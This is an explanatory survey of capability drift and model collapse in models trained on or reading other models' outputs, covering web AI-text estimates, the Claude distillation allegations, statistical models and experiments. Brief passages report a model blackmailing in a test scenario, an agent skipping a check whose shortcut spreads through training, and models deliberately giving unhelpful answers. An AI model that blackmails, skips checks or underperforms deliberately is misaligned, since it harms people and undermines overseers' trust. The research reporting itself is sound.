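# Capability drift in AI models that learn from or observe other models

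## What drift is and how one model's output reaches another

A large language model is a neural network that produces text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. At each step, the network takes in the text so far and assigns a probability to every possible next token. A program picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The probabilities depend on the network's weights, which are billions of numbers set during training. A growing share of training text now comes from other language models, as does much of the text that a model processes after training. Learning from or processing this text may change what a model can do or how it tends to behave, and this change is called capability drift.

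Developers train a model in stages. In pretraining, the network works through trillions of tokens, mostly web pages, books and code, and an algorithm adjusts the weights so that the token which actually came next gets a higher probability. The result is a base model, which continues text fluently but does not reliably answer questions or follow instructions. Fine-tuning comes next. In its commonest form, supervised fine-tuning (SFT), developers collect prompts with example responses and train the model to reproduce the responses. For a prompt x and a response y of T tokens, training lowers the loss

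L(θ) = − Σₜ log p_θ(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁), summed over t = 1 to T,

where θ stands for the weights and p_θ for the probability that the model assigns. Many developers then add preference tuning, in which the model learns to favour the better of two responses, and reinforcement learning, in which a score on each attempt at a task steers the weights.

This loss does not depend on who wrote y, so a model trained on people's text learns to write like those people. When another model wrote y, the text is called synthetic data, the model that wrote it is the teacher, and the model in training is the student. Training a student to imitate a teacher's outputs is called distillation. The trade publication Techzine traces the idea to 2006, when Rich Caruana's team found that a small classifier could learn from labels produced by a larger one. A well-known example is DistilBERT, a 2019 language model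 that is 40% smaller than Google's BERT and kept 97% of its performance. A developer who holds the teacher's weights can train the student on the teacher's full probabilities. An outsider with access only through a chat window or a paid interface usually has just the rollouts, which are complete responses or action sequences sampled from a model.

After training, a model's weights stay fixed and its output depends on its context, meaning the instructions, conversation, documents and earlier results that precede the next token. An agent is a program that runs a model in a loop. The model writes a command, such as a web search or a line of code. The program carries it out, adds the result to the context, and repeats the loop. The full record of messages, tool calls and results is the agent's trajectory. In a multi-agent pipeline, several agents pass work to each other, so one agent's output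 becomes part of another's context.

### Drift as a difference between two measurements

Drift is a change in a model's or agent's measured capability or behaviour relative to a fixed earlier reference. It takes two measurements on the same test. Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, give a definition of this kind for behaviour. They fine-tuned a seed model to show some tendency, for example superstitious optimism, then trained a series of models, each on outputs of the one before. GPT-4o-mini graded every model's answers to a fixed set of questions on a scale from 1 to 100. For the model of cycle j the change is

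Δⱼ = s(Mⱼ) − s(M_seed),

where s is the score on those questions. They counted a run as amplification, meaning growth of the tendency over generations, only if Δ reached 15 points in the fourth cycle or later, because smaller differences could come from noise in the grading.

A fixed reference matters because small changes can add up over generations. If each of five generations scores three points above its predecessor, comparing neighbours shows only differences well within the noise, yet the last model scores 15 points above the seed. The questions and the grader must also stay fixed, or the difference in scores mixes changes in the model with changes in the test. Drift in an agent can be measured the same way, by comparing its scores in two different contexts with the weights unchanged.

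The test can measure a capability, which is what a model can do when it tries, or a trait, which is a behavioural tendency such as flattery or refusal. The two are easy to confuse. The language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind tested models in a contrived scenario that offers an opportunity for blackmail. Google's Gemini 3 Flash showed the behaviour and Olmo 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, did not. The team thinks Olmo's result more likely reflects limited capability than better conduct, because its written reasoning almost never identified the opportunity.

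If a student starts to blackmail after training on a stronger teacher's outputs, it may have picked up the teacher's tendency, or it may already have had the tendency and only now understand the situation well enough to show it. The team also measured how often models blackmailed in the runs where their reasoning recognised the opportunity, which separates the two explanations at least roughly.

### Training and observation

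One model's output reaches another through training or observation. Training changes the student's weights, so the effect appears in every later conversation and in every copy of the student. Observation changes only the context. An agent that reads another agent's plan, code or complaint may act differently until that context is removed, usually at the end of the task. This effect is known as context conditioning.

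A web page written by one model can reach other models by both routes. If an agent retrieves the page during a search, the page affects the agent only during that task. If a crawler copies the page into a pretraining corpus, the page very slightly affects the weights of a future model.

An observation can affect behavior after the task ends in two ways. First, the agent may store notes in a file or database that its program loads into later contexts. This doesn't change the weights, and deleting the notes removes the effect. Second, the developer may select the trajectory as training data. For example, if agent A takes a shortcut that skips a check, agent B may find the shortcut in A's log, copy it, and succeed at its task. A developer who fine-tunes the next model on successful trajectories then trains it on the shortcut, and the new model may skip the check even with nothing from A in its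 context. To test whether a change is in the weights, a developer can run the changed agent again with an empty context and no stored notes. Any remaining difference from the reference is in the weights.

### How much of the web models write

The web is the broadest route by which one model's output enters another's training data, and the least deliberate. Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*, measured how much newly published text comes from models. They sampled pages from the Internet Archive for 33 monthly intervals between August 2022 and May 2025, using the oldest stored copy of each. They took the longest paragraph from each page, kept it if it was in English and had at least 100 words, and ran it through Pangram v3, an AI-text detector. The share classed as AI-generated or AI-assisted rose from zero before ChatGPT's release in November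 2022 to roughly 35% by mid-2025.

Crawlers collect old pages as well as new ones. Two later studies measured both together using Common Crawl, a nonprofit's open archive of the public web and a major source of pretraining text. Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, sampled 10,000 English-language pages from each of 49 crawls and counted how many an open version of the Pangram detector flagged as AI-written. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, scored 5.1 million pages in all languages from 71 crawls. They corrected their counts for detector errors, estimating the false alarm rate from crawls before 2022, when almost any flagged page had to be a mistake.

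| Study | Pages counted | Date | Share with AI-written or AI-edited text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dolezal and colleagues | Newly published, English | Mid-2025 | about 35% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | All English-language | July 2026 | 10% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | English, with a date after ChatGPT's release | July 2026 | 35% |
| Visokay and colleagues | All languages, at least 500 characters | August 2026 | about 24% |
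| Visokay and colleagues | English only, at least 500 characters | August 2026 | 32.8% |

The two 35% figures are not directly comparable, because one covers pages new in a given month and the other, published by Pew Research Center, covers pages from nearly four years. Only 10% to 15% of pages in a crawl carry a publication date, and Pew cautions that these are not a random subset.

The bigger puzzle is the distance between 10% and 32.8%, both for English pages from the same archive, a month apart, with the same open detector as the main instrument. Detector error explains some of it. If a detector flags a fraction f of all pages, catches a fraction S of the AI-written ones and wrongly flags a fraction F of the human ones, then the true share p is

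p = (f − F) / (S − F).

Pew's detector flagged about 1% of pages from before ChatGPT, which gives its false positive rate. Visokay and colleagues put the open detector's catch rate on English benchmark text at 72.5%. If 10% of pages are flagged, correcting for these two rates puts the AI-written share at about 12.6%, so an ordinary correction closes little of the gap to 32.8%. For 32.8% to be right, Pew's detector would have to catch only about 28% of AI-written pages at the setting Pew used.

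The teams chose different thresholds, and Visokay and colleagues excluded very short pages. Their correction is also weak, because their second detector for English pages hardly beat chance in their fitted model. The share is therefore uncertain by a factor of two or three, but its rise is much better established because all three studies find it. In the corrected series, the share across all languages grew by 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and early 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that.

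These numbers don't measure the share of model output in a training corpus, because developers filter a crawl heavily before they use it and AI-written text is unevenly spread. Visokay and colleagues estimate the AI-written share at 27.5% for pages on the least-linked sites, 11.6% on the most-linked, and about 6% on .edu and .gov domains. Favouring institutional sites when filtering would therefore lower the share, though favouring clean, fluent prose might raise it.

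The character of AI-written text matters as well as its quantity. Dolezal and colleagues found that AI-written pages were more similar to each other in meaning than other pages were (an average similarity of 0.070 against 0.053) and scored about twice as high for positive sentiment. They found no significant link between the amount of AI text and factual errors or uniformity of style. Pretraining on these pages could pass their positive tone on to a new model. Their narrower content is relevant to model collapse, in which models trained on model outputs over generations lose rare content and then quality.

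A page that one company's model wrote can also end up in a competitor's corpus. In *What happens when generative AI models train recursively*, Vu, Reeves and Wenger (2025) reviewed developers' published accounts of their training data and found heavy overlap. Versions of GPT, Llama, PaLM and Phi all drew on Common Crawl, and GPT, Llama and PaLM also shared Wikipedia and collections of books. For each new version, developers tended to reuse old data and add newly scraped pages. Most of this evidence concerns models from 2023 or earlier, before AI-written pages were common, so it is only a reasonable guess that current corpora overlap as much.

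### Model output that developers add on purpose

Dolezal and colleagues expect AI-written web pages to affect pretraining but mostly not the later stages of training, because developers use newly generated data there. This is plausible for web pages, but models often generate that new data, so model output reaches the later stages more directly.

The best-documented case is Olmo 3, a family of models with 7 and 32 billion parameters. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) released the data, code and intermediate checkpoints for every stage of development. Pretraining used up to 5.9 trillion tokens, which the team drew from a pool of about 9 trillion by removing duplicates and repeating the better material. A second stage of 100 billion tokens deliberately included thinking traces, the step-by-step text that a reasoning model produces before its answer. The fine-tuning data for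 the reasoning version, Olmo 3 Think, also contains synthetic examples with long thinking traces.

Google DeepMind's team, which reused 10,000 of the fine-tuning prompts, reports that the responses came from a mixture of Alibaba's reasoning model QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1. Olmo 3 Think therefore learned part of its reasoning style from the models of two developers that took no part in the project. Because the second stage included thinking traces, even the base model has been exposed to model output. An experimenter who wants a reference without that exposure has to go back to an earlier checkpoint, where the web pages may still include some model output.

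The team used the Olmo data to study hereditary traits, which pass to students in distillation even after developers filter out examples of them. Olmo 3 is useful here because its records show which text came from a teacher, which teacher produced it, and at what stage the student trained on it.

### The allegations about Claude

Distillation from a closed model leaves no such public record, because customers use the outputs privately. The most detailed account of it comes from Anthropic, whose model Claude was the alleged teacher. On 23 February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese developers of extracting Claude's capabilities on an industrial scale. Anthropic attributes over 150,000 exchanges to DeepSeek, over 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and over 13 million to MiniMax, through about 24,000 accounts that it calls fraudulent. Anthropic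 does not offer Claude commercially in China.

According to Anthropic, the prompts concentrated on reasoning, coding and tool use. Some asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind a finished answer, which would yield thinking traces for SFT. Others had Claude grade responses against a rubric, and such grades can serve as the score in reinforcement learning. The teacher's judgements then shape the student's weights, even though the student never imitates the teacher's sentences.

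Anthropic bases its attributions on correlated network addresses, request metadata, infrastructure indicators and, in some cases, confirmation from other companies. Logs can show that accounts linked to a firm sent the traffic, but Anthropic kept its logs private and published its conclusions and one approximate sample prompt. Anthropic infers from the pattern of requests that the firms trained on the replies. This inference is strongest for MiniMax, where Anthropic says that the timing matched the firm's public product roadmap and that half the traffic moved to a new Claude model within 24 hours of its release. Anthropic's statement includes no test of whether this training made any student model more capable. Anthropic also has a stake in these claims, because it competes with the firms and uses the case to argue for export controls on chips.

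The statement includes no reply from DeepSeek, Moonshot or MiniMax. Critics elsewhere have challenged the framing more than the facts. Fortune (2026), which reported the allegations a day later, asked where standard industry practice begins. Anthropic itself acknowledges that distillation is a widely used and legitimate method that developers routinely apply to their own models. Techzine accepts that the Chinese firms broke the terms of service but sees the harm as mainly a problem for the vendors, at least in the short term. It points out that American developers took content from the internet without asking, and that OpenAI was still telling customers how to distill its models in October 2024.

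Techzine also reports that Anthropic later accused Alibaba of a larger campaign, with 28.8 million conversations through 25,000 accounts. It cautions that the campaign may not have succeeded, because recent models can detect distillation attempts and deliberately give unhelpful answers. The number of conversations in any such campaign is therefore at most an upper limit on the number of useful training examples it produced.

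### Undisclosed training data

Most current models have nothing comparable to the Olmo record. Vu and colleagues found no specific information about training data in the papers that accompany models published after 2023, and suggest that copyright lawsuits may be the reason. Meta listed the sources for the first Llama model by name, including Common Crawl, Wikipedia and Stack Exchange. For the second, it mentioned only a new mix of publicly available online data, and for the third, a variety of sources with knowledge up to the end of 2023. OpenAI named the datasets used to train GPT-3 but gave no information for GPT-4.

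Outsiders therefore cannot tell what fraction of a closed model's training text came from other models, or which models those were. The detectors used in the web studies estimate whether a model was involved in writing a text, but not which model. Even a complete list of sources would not establish what effect those sources had, because a student model can resemble a supposed teacher for other reasons, such as a shared web corpus.

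To attribute drift to a teacher's text, researchers have to train the same base model twice, changing only that text, and give both resulting models the same test. Google DeepMind could do this with Gemini because it owns the base model. Outside researchers can do it with a developer's actual training data only if the developer has published it, as the Allen Institute did.

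## Mathematical models of training on model outputs

A mathematical model can isolate the effect of training on model outputs because it can leave out everything else that changes between generations. The simplest one replaces the language model with a Gaussian (normal) distribution. The first generation has mean μ₀ and variance σ₀². Each later generation is a new Gaussian fitted to n numbers drawn from the previous one, much as a student model is trained on its teacher's outputs.

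### Refitting a Gaussian

The standard method of fitting is maximum likelihood, which picks the mean and variance that make the sample most probable:

μ̂ = (1/n) Σ xᵢ and σ̂² = (1/n) Σ (xᵢ − μ̂)².

This variance estimate comes out slightly too small on average, because it measures distances from the sample's own mean, and a sample lies closer to its own mean than to the true one. The average shortfall is a factor of exactly (n − 1)/n, so after t generations

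E[σₜ²] = (1 − 1/n)ᵗ σ₀².

With n = 100, each generation loses 1% of the variance on average. After 100 generations, 0.99¹⁰⁰ of it is left, or about 37%.

Dividing by n − 1 instead of n keeps the average variance across runs constant, but the variance in a typical run still shrinks. With this correction, each generation multiplies the variance by a random factor whose average is 1, and repeated multiplication by such factors tends to shrink a number. For example, a rise of 10% followed by a fall of 10% leaves 99%. The average stays constant because a few runs have very large variances, while the variances of nearly all the others approach zero. For n = 100, the median run keeps about 36% of its variance after 100 generations with the correction, and about 13% without it.

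A developer trains one chain of models, so the typical run matters more than the average across many chains. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) argues for this reason that collapse should be defined by what happens with near certainty in a single chain. Seddik, Chen and colleagues (2024) reached a similar result for a simple statistical model of language in *How Bad is Training on Synthetic Data?* In that model, training on synthetic data alone always ended in collapse, even though every fit was unbiased.

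Rare content disappears first, partly because a small sample usually misses it. An event with a probability of 1 in 1,000 is absent from about 90% of samples of 100. Narrowing a distribution also affects its edges far more than its centre. If the variance falls to 37% of its original value and the mean stays the same, the share of draws more than one original standard deviation from the mean falls from 32% to 10%. The share more than three original standard deviations away falls from about 1 in 370 to about 1 in 1.4 million.

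In a model that only counts how often each word appears, a word missing from one training sample gets probability zero, and no later generation can produce it. A neural network never assigns a probability of exactly zero, so it loses words more gradually.

The Gaussian loop contains only sampling error, which a larger n reduces. Ilia Shumailov and colleagues, who first formalised model collapse, named two other sources of error, which *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (2025) summarises. A model may be unable to represent the true distribution, or training may fail to find the best version of the model. More data doesn't necessarily fix either problem.

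### Replacing, accumulating and subsampling data

The Gaussian loop also discards all earlier data at every step, which is called replacement. Under accumulation, each generation adds its outputs to all earlier data, including the original real data. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024) compared the two in a model of linear regression that Elvis Dohmatob and colleagues had used earlier.

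Each input x is a list of d numbers, and its label is y = x·w* + noise, where w* is the true set of weights and the noise has variance σ². The first model estimates w* by least squares from n examples. It then labels the same inputs, with fresh noise, and the second model trains on those labels. Let eₜ be the estimation error that the noise in batch t adds. Under replacement,

ŵₜ = ŵₜ₋₁ + eₜ.

The errors are independent, so their expected squares add up. If V is the test error of the first model, the test error after t generations is tV. For inputs with equal variance in every direction, V = σ²d/(n − d − 1).

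Under accumulation, batch t makes up only 1/t of the training set, and its noise moves the estimate by only 1/t as much:

ŵₜ = ŵₜ₋₁ + eₜ/t.

Squaring turns 1/t into 1/t², so the total error is V(1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/t²). The sum in parentheses stays below π²/6, or about 1.645, for any number of generations.

An accumulated dataset is also larger, and its size alone might explain the benefit. To separate the two effects, Gerstgrasser and colleagues considered an intermediate case in which each dataset is as large as the accumulated one but comes entirely from the latest model. The terms are then 1/t instead of 1/t², and the error grows without limit, though slowly.

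| Training data | Error at generation 10 | Error at generation 100 | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latest outputs only, fixed size | 10 V | 100 V | none |
| Latest outputs only, growing size | 2.93 V | 5.19 V | none |
| All data so far | 1.55 V | 1.63 V | 1.645 V |

Keeping the old data therefore bounds the error, even though real data makes up just 1% of the accumulated set by generation 100. Most of the remaining data comes from early generations or from models anchored to them, so new noise has little effect.

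Training on all the accumulated data requires more computation in each generation. Under accumulate-and-subsample, a developer keeps the whole pool of data but trains on a random sample of fixed size. The error stays bounded because the pool still holds the old data, but it is higher than under full accumulation because each model sees only part of the pool. Vu and colleagues consider this regime the closest to practice, because developers reuse old data but have limited computing power.

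### Harm from a fixed share of synthetic data

A bounded error can still be a harmful one. Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Strong Model Collapse*, studied a single round of regression on a mixture of real and synthetic examples. Their synthetic labels come from a wrong rule, w* + δ, where δ is a systematic mistake. If a share p of the examples is synthetic, the fit settles near a weighted average of the right and wrong rules, which is w* + pδ. Squaring the displacement gives the test error:

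E ≈ σ²d/n + p²c²,

where c² is the average squared gap between the two rules' answers. The first term is ordinary estimation error and falls as the data grow. The second doesn't depend on n, so it leaves a floor that no amount of further data in the same proportions can lower.

A synthetic share of only 1% can produce this effect, as Dohmatob and colleagues emphasise, but the floor is proportional to p² and so may be very low. If σ² and c² both equal 1, the floor is 0.01 for a 10% share and 0.0001 for a 1% share. The ordinary error falls to these levels at 100 and 10,000 examples per input dimension, respectively. A small synthetic share therefore matters mainly to a developer who has already greatly reduced every other error.

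This result is compatible with the π²/6 bound because the two models assume different kinds of mistakes. In the accumulation model, teachers' mistakes are random and shrink as n grows. In *Strong Model Collapse*, the mistake has a fixed size and direction, like a false belief that a teacher repeats in every document. Language models make both kinds, and adding more text from the same teacher averages out the random mistakes but reinforces the systematic ones.

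The value of c² also depends on how the teacher produces the text. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) reports that one round of pretraining on rephrased human text, mixed with natural text, did not necessarily hurt performance, while textbook-style text written from scratch often did.

Dohmatob and colleagues tested two remedies within their model. Giving synthetic examples a lower weight helped only as that weight approached zero, which amounts to discarding them. Repeatedly retraining on a fresh mixture of real data and the latest model's outputs restored the normal improvement in performance as data increases. But this method requires a developer to know which examples are real, and in simulations it performed worse than training on the real half alone.

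Using a larger model does not reliably help either. When the synthetic data was poor, larger models generally degraded more, although the theory predicts that this can reverse once a model has more adjustable parameters than training examples.

### The dispute over what collapse means

Gerstgrasser and colleagues use "collapse" to mean that error grows without limit over generations, while Dohmatob and colleagues use it to mean that error stops falling as data are added. A chain of models can therefore collapse by one definition and not the other. In *Position*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) annotated 28 papers and found eight definitions. Some are based on the error on real data, which may rise catastrophically, rise at all, or grow without bound. Others are based on the outputs, which may lose variance, lose rare cases, lose or blur real categories, or include things with no counterpart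 in real data. Another, used in *Strong Model Collapse*, is a change in how error falls as data are added.

Schaeffer and colleagues point out that in the Gaussian loop, the error can diverge because the mean wanders, even as the tails vanish. The mean of each fit moves at random, by a step with variance σₜ²/n. If the variance estimate divides by n − 1, the expected variance stays at σ₀², so after t generations the mean's expected squared distance from its starting point is tσ₀²/n, which grows without limit. If the estimate divides by n instead, the steps shrink and the expected squared distance never exceeds σ₀², so the average error does not diverge.

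Researchers have drawn opposite conclusions from the same figure because they define collapse differently. Sina Alemohammad and colleagues retrained an image generator on a growing mixture of real and generated faces. Its error doubled by the fifth generation and then levelled off. Alemohammad and colleagues called this collapse because the error had risen, while Gerstgrasser and colleagues took the plateau as evidence that accumulating data avoids collapse.

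Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that the catastrophic predictions mostly rely on developers deleting all their old data, which developers don't do, and that the loss of rare content is a more serious threat. Schaeffer and co-author Sanmi Koyejo also worked on the accumulation paper, so they are defending their own choice of regime. Vu and colleagues' review of developers' practices supports their claim about deletion. But their objection does not apply to the floor in *Strong Model Collapse*, which appears even when no real data is deleted.

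The right test for drift depends on how drift is defined. Average loss is a poor way to detect missing tails. If a model's loss doubles on a topic that makes up 0.1% of the text and was previously no harder than the rest, the model's average loss rises by only 0.1%. A test of rare cases would show the change more clearly.

### Several developers and one web

The models so far follow a single line of descent, but many developers' models write for the same web. Vu, Reeves and Wenger (2026), in *What Happens When Generative AI Models Train Recursively on Each Other's Outputs?*, extended the regression model to K developers. Each has private real data, and all of them share a set of public real data. In every generation, the K current models label new examples, which go into a common pool. Developer k then fits its next model by minimising

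(1 − α)β · L(private data of k) + (1 − α)(1 − β) · L(public data) + (α/K) · L(generated data),

where L is the squared error summed over a dataset. The parameter α is the weight on newly generated data, and β divides the remaining weight between private and public data. The paper's text defines β as the public share, but its equations attach β to the private data, as here.

A toy case shows what α does. Suppose two models each output a single number. The first developer's private data has a target of 0 and the second's has a target of 1, with no public data. Each new model gives weight 1 − α to its own target and α to the average output of both current models. The models start at 0 and 1, so the average is ½, and the next generation is

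m₁ = α/2 and m₂ = (1 − α) + α/2 = 1 − α/2.

The average is still ½, so the models stay where they are, with a gap of 1 − α between them. With α = 0.5, they end at 0.25 and 0.75. The first model has moved a quarter of the way to a target that never appeared in its developer's data, which is transfer. The gap between the models has also halved, which is homogenization.

In this example, transfer and homogenization are the same movement, and whether it helps depends on why the targets differ. Both developers lose something if 0 and 1 are two house styles, but one developer gains if one of the targets is a factual error.

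Transfer has a clearer benefit when the private datasets cover different subjects. Suppose only developer 2 has data on some quantity whose true value is 1. Its model starts at 1, and developer 1's model starts with a guess of 0. Developer 1 has nothing else to train on, so its next model takes the average of the pool. Developer 2 gives half its weight to its real data and half to the pool. After one generation, the models' estimates are 0.5 and 0.75. Developer 2's model has become worse because the pool contains the other model's bad guesses. Both errors then shrink by a quarter in each generation, and after ten generations developer 1's model is within 4% of the true value.

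Vu and colleagues proved the general version, in which each developer's expected estimate is a weighted combination of the separate fits to every developer's private data and to the public data. Developer 1 initially gives no weight to developer 2's private data, but gives it some after the first exchange, despite never seeing it. Homogenization is complete when all developers have the same weights. If every developer's data reflect one underlying truth and certain conditions on the mixture hold, all the estimates converge on that truth on average, even when some began with gaps.

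This result holds only if α stays below 1. In the toy case, suppose sampling adds noise of variance s² to the average output in each generation. The variance of the average then settles at α²s²/(1 − α²), which is 0.33s² for α = 0.5 and about 4.3s² for α = 0.9. At α = 1 the variance grows without limit because there is no real data to keep the models from drifting, even though they agree perfectly with each other.

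Vu and colleagues also compared the error with that of an ideal developer who holds all the real data. In a simulated system of four models, each with private data covering only part of the problem, α = β = 0.5 gave the best overall result among the mixtures they plotted. This optimum is specific to their simulated data and isn't a recommended setting for language models, though they also ran experiments on small ones.

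*When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (Wu, Zhou and Su, 2026) allows any pattern of connections between models, rather than assuming that every developer learns from every other. An arrow runs from each source to each model that trains on it. Sources that never change, such as a body of real data or a frozen model, count as stable. The paper defines collapse as an error much larger than the same amount of natural data would give. Whether a model collapses depends on whether it takes in outputs from other models that have no path back to a stable source.

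One example network has six nodes. Model 4 trains only on its own outputs, so its errors build up without limit. Model 5 trains on model 4 and a stable source, and it collapses too, because the stable source cannot cancel errors that keep growing. Model 6 doesn't collapse, even though it trains only on model 3, which trains on two stable sources. This fits ordinary distillation, where a student can do well on purely synthetic text because its teacher stays fixed. The analysis assumes that all the models have the same target, so it cannot distinguish useful agreement from a loss of variety.

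### A shared pool of text

Models can also converge without retraining. *LLM Web Dynamics* (Wang, Pang and colleagues, 2025) simulates a small internet in which several models repeatedly answer the same question. In each round, every model reads a random sample from a common pool of texts, writes an answer and posts it to the pool. The paper treats this context conditioning as a substitute for training that takes less compute.

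If N models each add one text per round to a pool that starts with A₀ human texts, the model-written share of the pool after t rounds is Nt/(A₀ + Nt). With three models and 20 human posts, the pool is 90% model-written after 60 rounds. In a run of that size, models from Meta, DeepSeek and Mistral answered a question about Bitcoin, and a measure of the distance between their average answers fell from over 20 to about 5.

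To explain the convergence, Wang and colleagues replaced each language model with a mixture of fixed Gaussians. Each Gaussian stands for one type of answer, and a model differs from the others only in how much weight it gives each type. After sampling k texts, every model moves its weights towards those in the pool, by a fraction 1/k for each text. All the models move towards the same expected values, so any difference between two of them shrinks by a factor of

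(1 − 1/k)ᵏ ≈ 1/e ≈ 0.37

per round, and tends to zero.

The proof is a sketch that covers only averages, assumes that the Gaussians barely overlap, and starts from a pool with no human text. It also predicts more convergence than language models are likely to show, because the mixture models have no equivalent of the private data in Vu and colleagues' model to keep them apart. A language model does keep its trained weights, and the authors expect real systems to settle at a small distance that may be above zero.

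### Selection, verification and reinforcement learning

In all of these models, students train on whatever their teachers produce, whereas real developers select which outputs to use. Gerstgrasser and colleagues left human filtering of outputs to future work, and Dohmatob and colleagues noted in 2024 that such filtering still lacked rigorous analysis.

Filtering synthetic data with a checker can make it more accurate than the teacher that generated it. Suppose a teacher answers 60% of questions correctly, and a checker accepts 90% of correct answers and 10% of wrong ones. Of the accepted answers, 0.54/(0.54 + 0.04), or 93%, are correct. The extra information comes from the checker, which might be a program that runs code or a person with an answer key. The regression models have no source of information beyond the original data, so they can't represent a student that outperforms its teacher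 in this way.

Selection can also do harm much faster than sampling error. If a filter keeps only the outputs of a Gaussian that lie within one standard deviation of the mean, perhaps because unusual answers look like mistakes, the variance falls to 29% of its original value in one generation. Sampling error with n = 100 takes more than 100 generations, on average, to reduce the variance that much.

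Reinforcement learning differs even more from these mathematical models. If an AI model solves a problem in 1% of its attempts and only those attempts pass the tests, they earn all the reward, and training makes a rare output common, whereas the Gaussian loop makes rare outputs rarer. Reinforcement learning can also make a bad habit common if the habit raises the score.

The regression models also measure a single error and have no separate quantity for traits. They can describe a student that learns what its teacher's examples contain, but not one that picks up a trait from text with no visible connection to it. That second case requires a different theorem, about students that start from the same weights as their teacher.

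## Experiments with repeated training across model generations

Experiments with real language models can test these predictions, though on a far smaller scale than commercial training. Many report perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token. A model with a perplexity of 20 on some text is, on average, as uncertain about each next token as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely ones. If its perplexity on human text rises, it has become worse at predicting what people write.

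*AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) made model collapse widely known. The researchers fine-tuned OPT-125m, a Meta model with 125 million parameters, on Wikipedia articles, used it to generate a new dataset, trained the next generation on that dataset, and repeated the process. Later generations became worse at predicting real Wikipedia text. Their outputs became concentrated in text to which the first model assigned high probability, but also included a growing tail of strange text that the first model would hardly ever have produced. When the researchers kept a random tenth of the original data in every generation's training set, performance declined only slightly.

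*Can Generative Artificial Intelligence Survive Data Contamination?* (2026) used a similar design for 50 rounds, repeatedly fine-tuning a GPT model of the same size on a larger set of Wikipedia articles. With no real data, output diversity fell almost to zero and perplexity on real text kept rising. When 10% of the training data was real, diversity held up and perplexity kept falling, probably because every round gave the model more real text.

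Gerstgrasser and colleagues found the same contrast between replacing and accumulating data when they trained small language models on children's stories. The contrast was qualitatively the same when they used only a fifth of the stories. The models with accumulated data were trained for more steps, so the comparison does not control for computation.

### Several models training on each other's text

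Vu and colleagues tested their shared-web model on three copies of OPT-350m. They fine-tuned each copy on a different private dataset: science exam questions, a second set of grade-school science questions, and grade-school maths problems. A collection of books represented public data. In each of 15 generations, the models completed prompts from their private datasets, and the completions went into a common pool. Each model then trained for 100 steps on a new mixture of 12,500 examples. In the middle setting, half of the mixture was generated text, a quarter was private data and a quarter came from the books.

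Without generated text, each model did worse on the tasks its own data did not cover. In a version with two models, the first had a loss of about 3 on the second model's task, compared with about 2 for the second model (perplexities of about 20 and 7). Once the mixture included generated text, the first model's loss fell to about 2. It improved on unfamiliar material and converged with the second model at the same time, as in the toy case with two targets.

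The experiment shows less about capability than the word "task" suggests. A model with a lower loss on maths problems assigns a higher probability to the text of the solutions, but it may still get the answers wrong. Two models can also have the same loss and give different answers, so equal losses are weak evidence of homogenization. The prompts came from the private datasets, and if they stayed in the training text, some of the gain came from questions that people had written.

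### How the human data affects the decline

Kovač, Perez and colleagues (2025), in *Recursive Training Loops in LLMs*, asked whether some kinds of human text make a chain of models decline faster. Each chain started with 8,000 human texts from Twitter, Reddit or Wikipedia. Every generation added 4,000 texts to a pool, some written by the current model and the rest newly sampled from humans. The next model trained on 4,000 texts from the pool, starting from a fresh base model chosen from four with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters. After 20 generations, a larger Llama model graded the quality of the outputs, and a separate measure tracked how much they varied in meaning.

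On one set of tweets, the outputs barely changed when one in 16 of the added texts was synthetic. The losses of quality and diversity grew as the synthetic share rose to a half, then levelled off. A chain that was half human therefore declined about as much as a fully synthetic one. This seems to conflict with the Wikipedia experiments, where a tenth of real data was enough for stability. The experiments used different measures, training procedures and text. The text may matter, because two other datasets, of Reddit posts and senators' tweets, showed only small losses in the same setup as the first set of tweets. These results don't establish a single safe proportion of human data.

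To find out which properties matter, Kovač and colleagues divided four of the datasets into 800 clusters of similar texts and ran two chains on each, with synthetic shares of an eighth and a quarter. They then used regression to relate six properties of each cluster to the losses after 20 generations:

| Property of the human text | Association with decline |
|---|---|
| More varied wording | Faster, the most consistent result |
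| Longer texts | Faster loss of quality |
| Meanings clustered around one centre | Faster |
| Higher quality | Slower |
| More varied meaning | Slower loss of quality |

The sixth property, positive tone, had no consistent effect. The regressions compare clusters that already differed, so an unmeasured property could explain some of these associations. Editing a dataset to use plainer words might therefore not slow its decline.

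Decline in one kind of text hardly spread to another. When models trained on tweets, Reddit posts and Wikipedia paragraphs together, 21 of the 108 estimated effects were statistically significant, but only three were effects of one source on another. With 72 cross-source effects and a 5% threshold, chance alone would produce three or four significant results. A model could therefore get worse at writing forum posts while its encyclopedia prose stays much the same, and a single average score would partly hide the change.

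The same setup tested political lean, using tweets by US senators. Chains that started far to the left or right moved towards the centre, as neutral tweets replaced extreme ones. Chains that started moderately left moved further left, while those that started moderately right ended up on the left. This pattern is consistent with all the chains approaching one point slightly left of centre. The default tendencies of the base models may set that point, since each generation starts from a fresh one.

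### One teacher or several

Developers can change the number of teacher models as well as the share of human data. Schaffelder and Gatt (2025), in *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets*, varied the number of teachers in a single round of fine-tuning. Their students were Llama 3.1 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters. They took about 15,000 instructions with human answers and generated alternative answers, either with a Llama model alone or with several models, including Llama. They then measured the original student's perplexity on the fine-tuned model's outputs, which is higher when the original predicts them less well. A low perplexity suggests that the outputs have narrowed to text the original was already likely to produce.

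| Fine-tuning data | Perplexity, 8B student | Perplexity, 70B student |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.30 | 1.20 |
| Answers from Llama alone | 1.26 | 1.15 |
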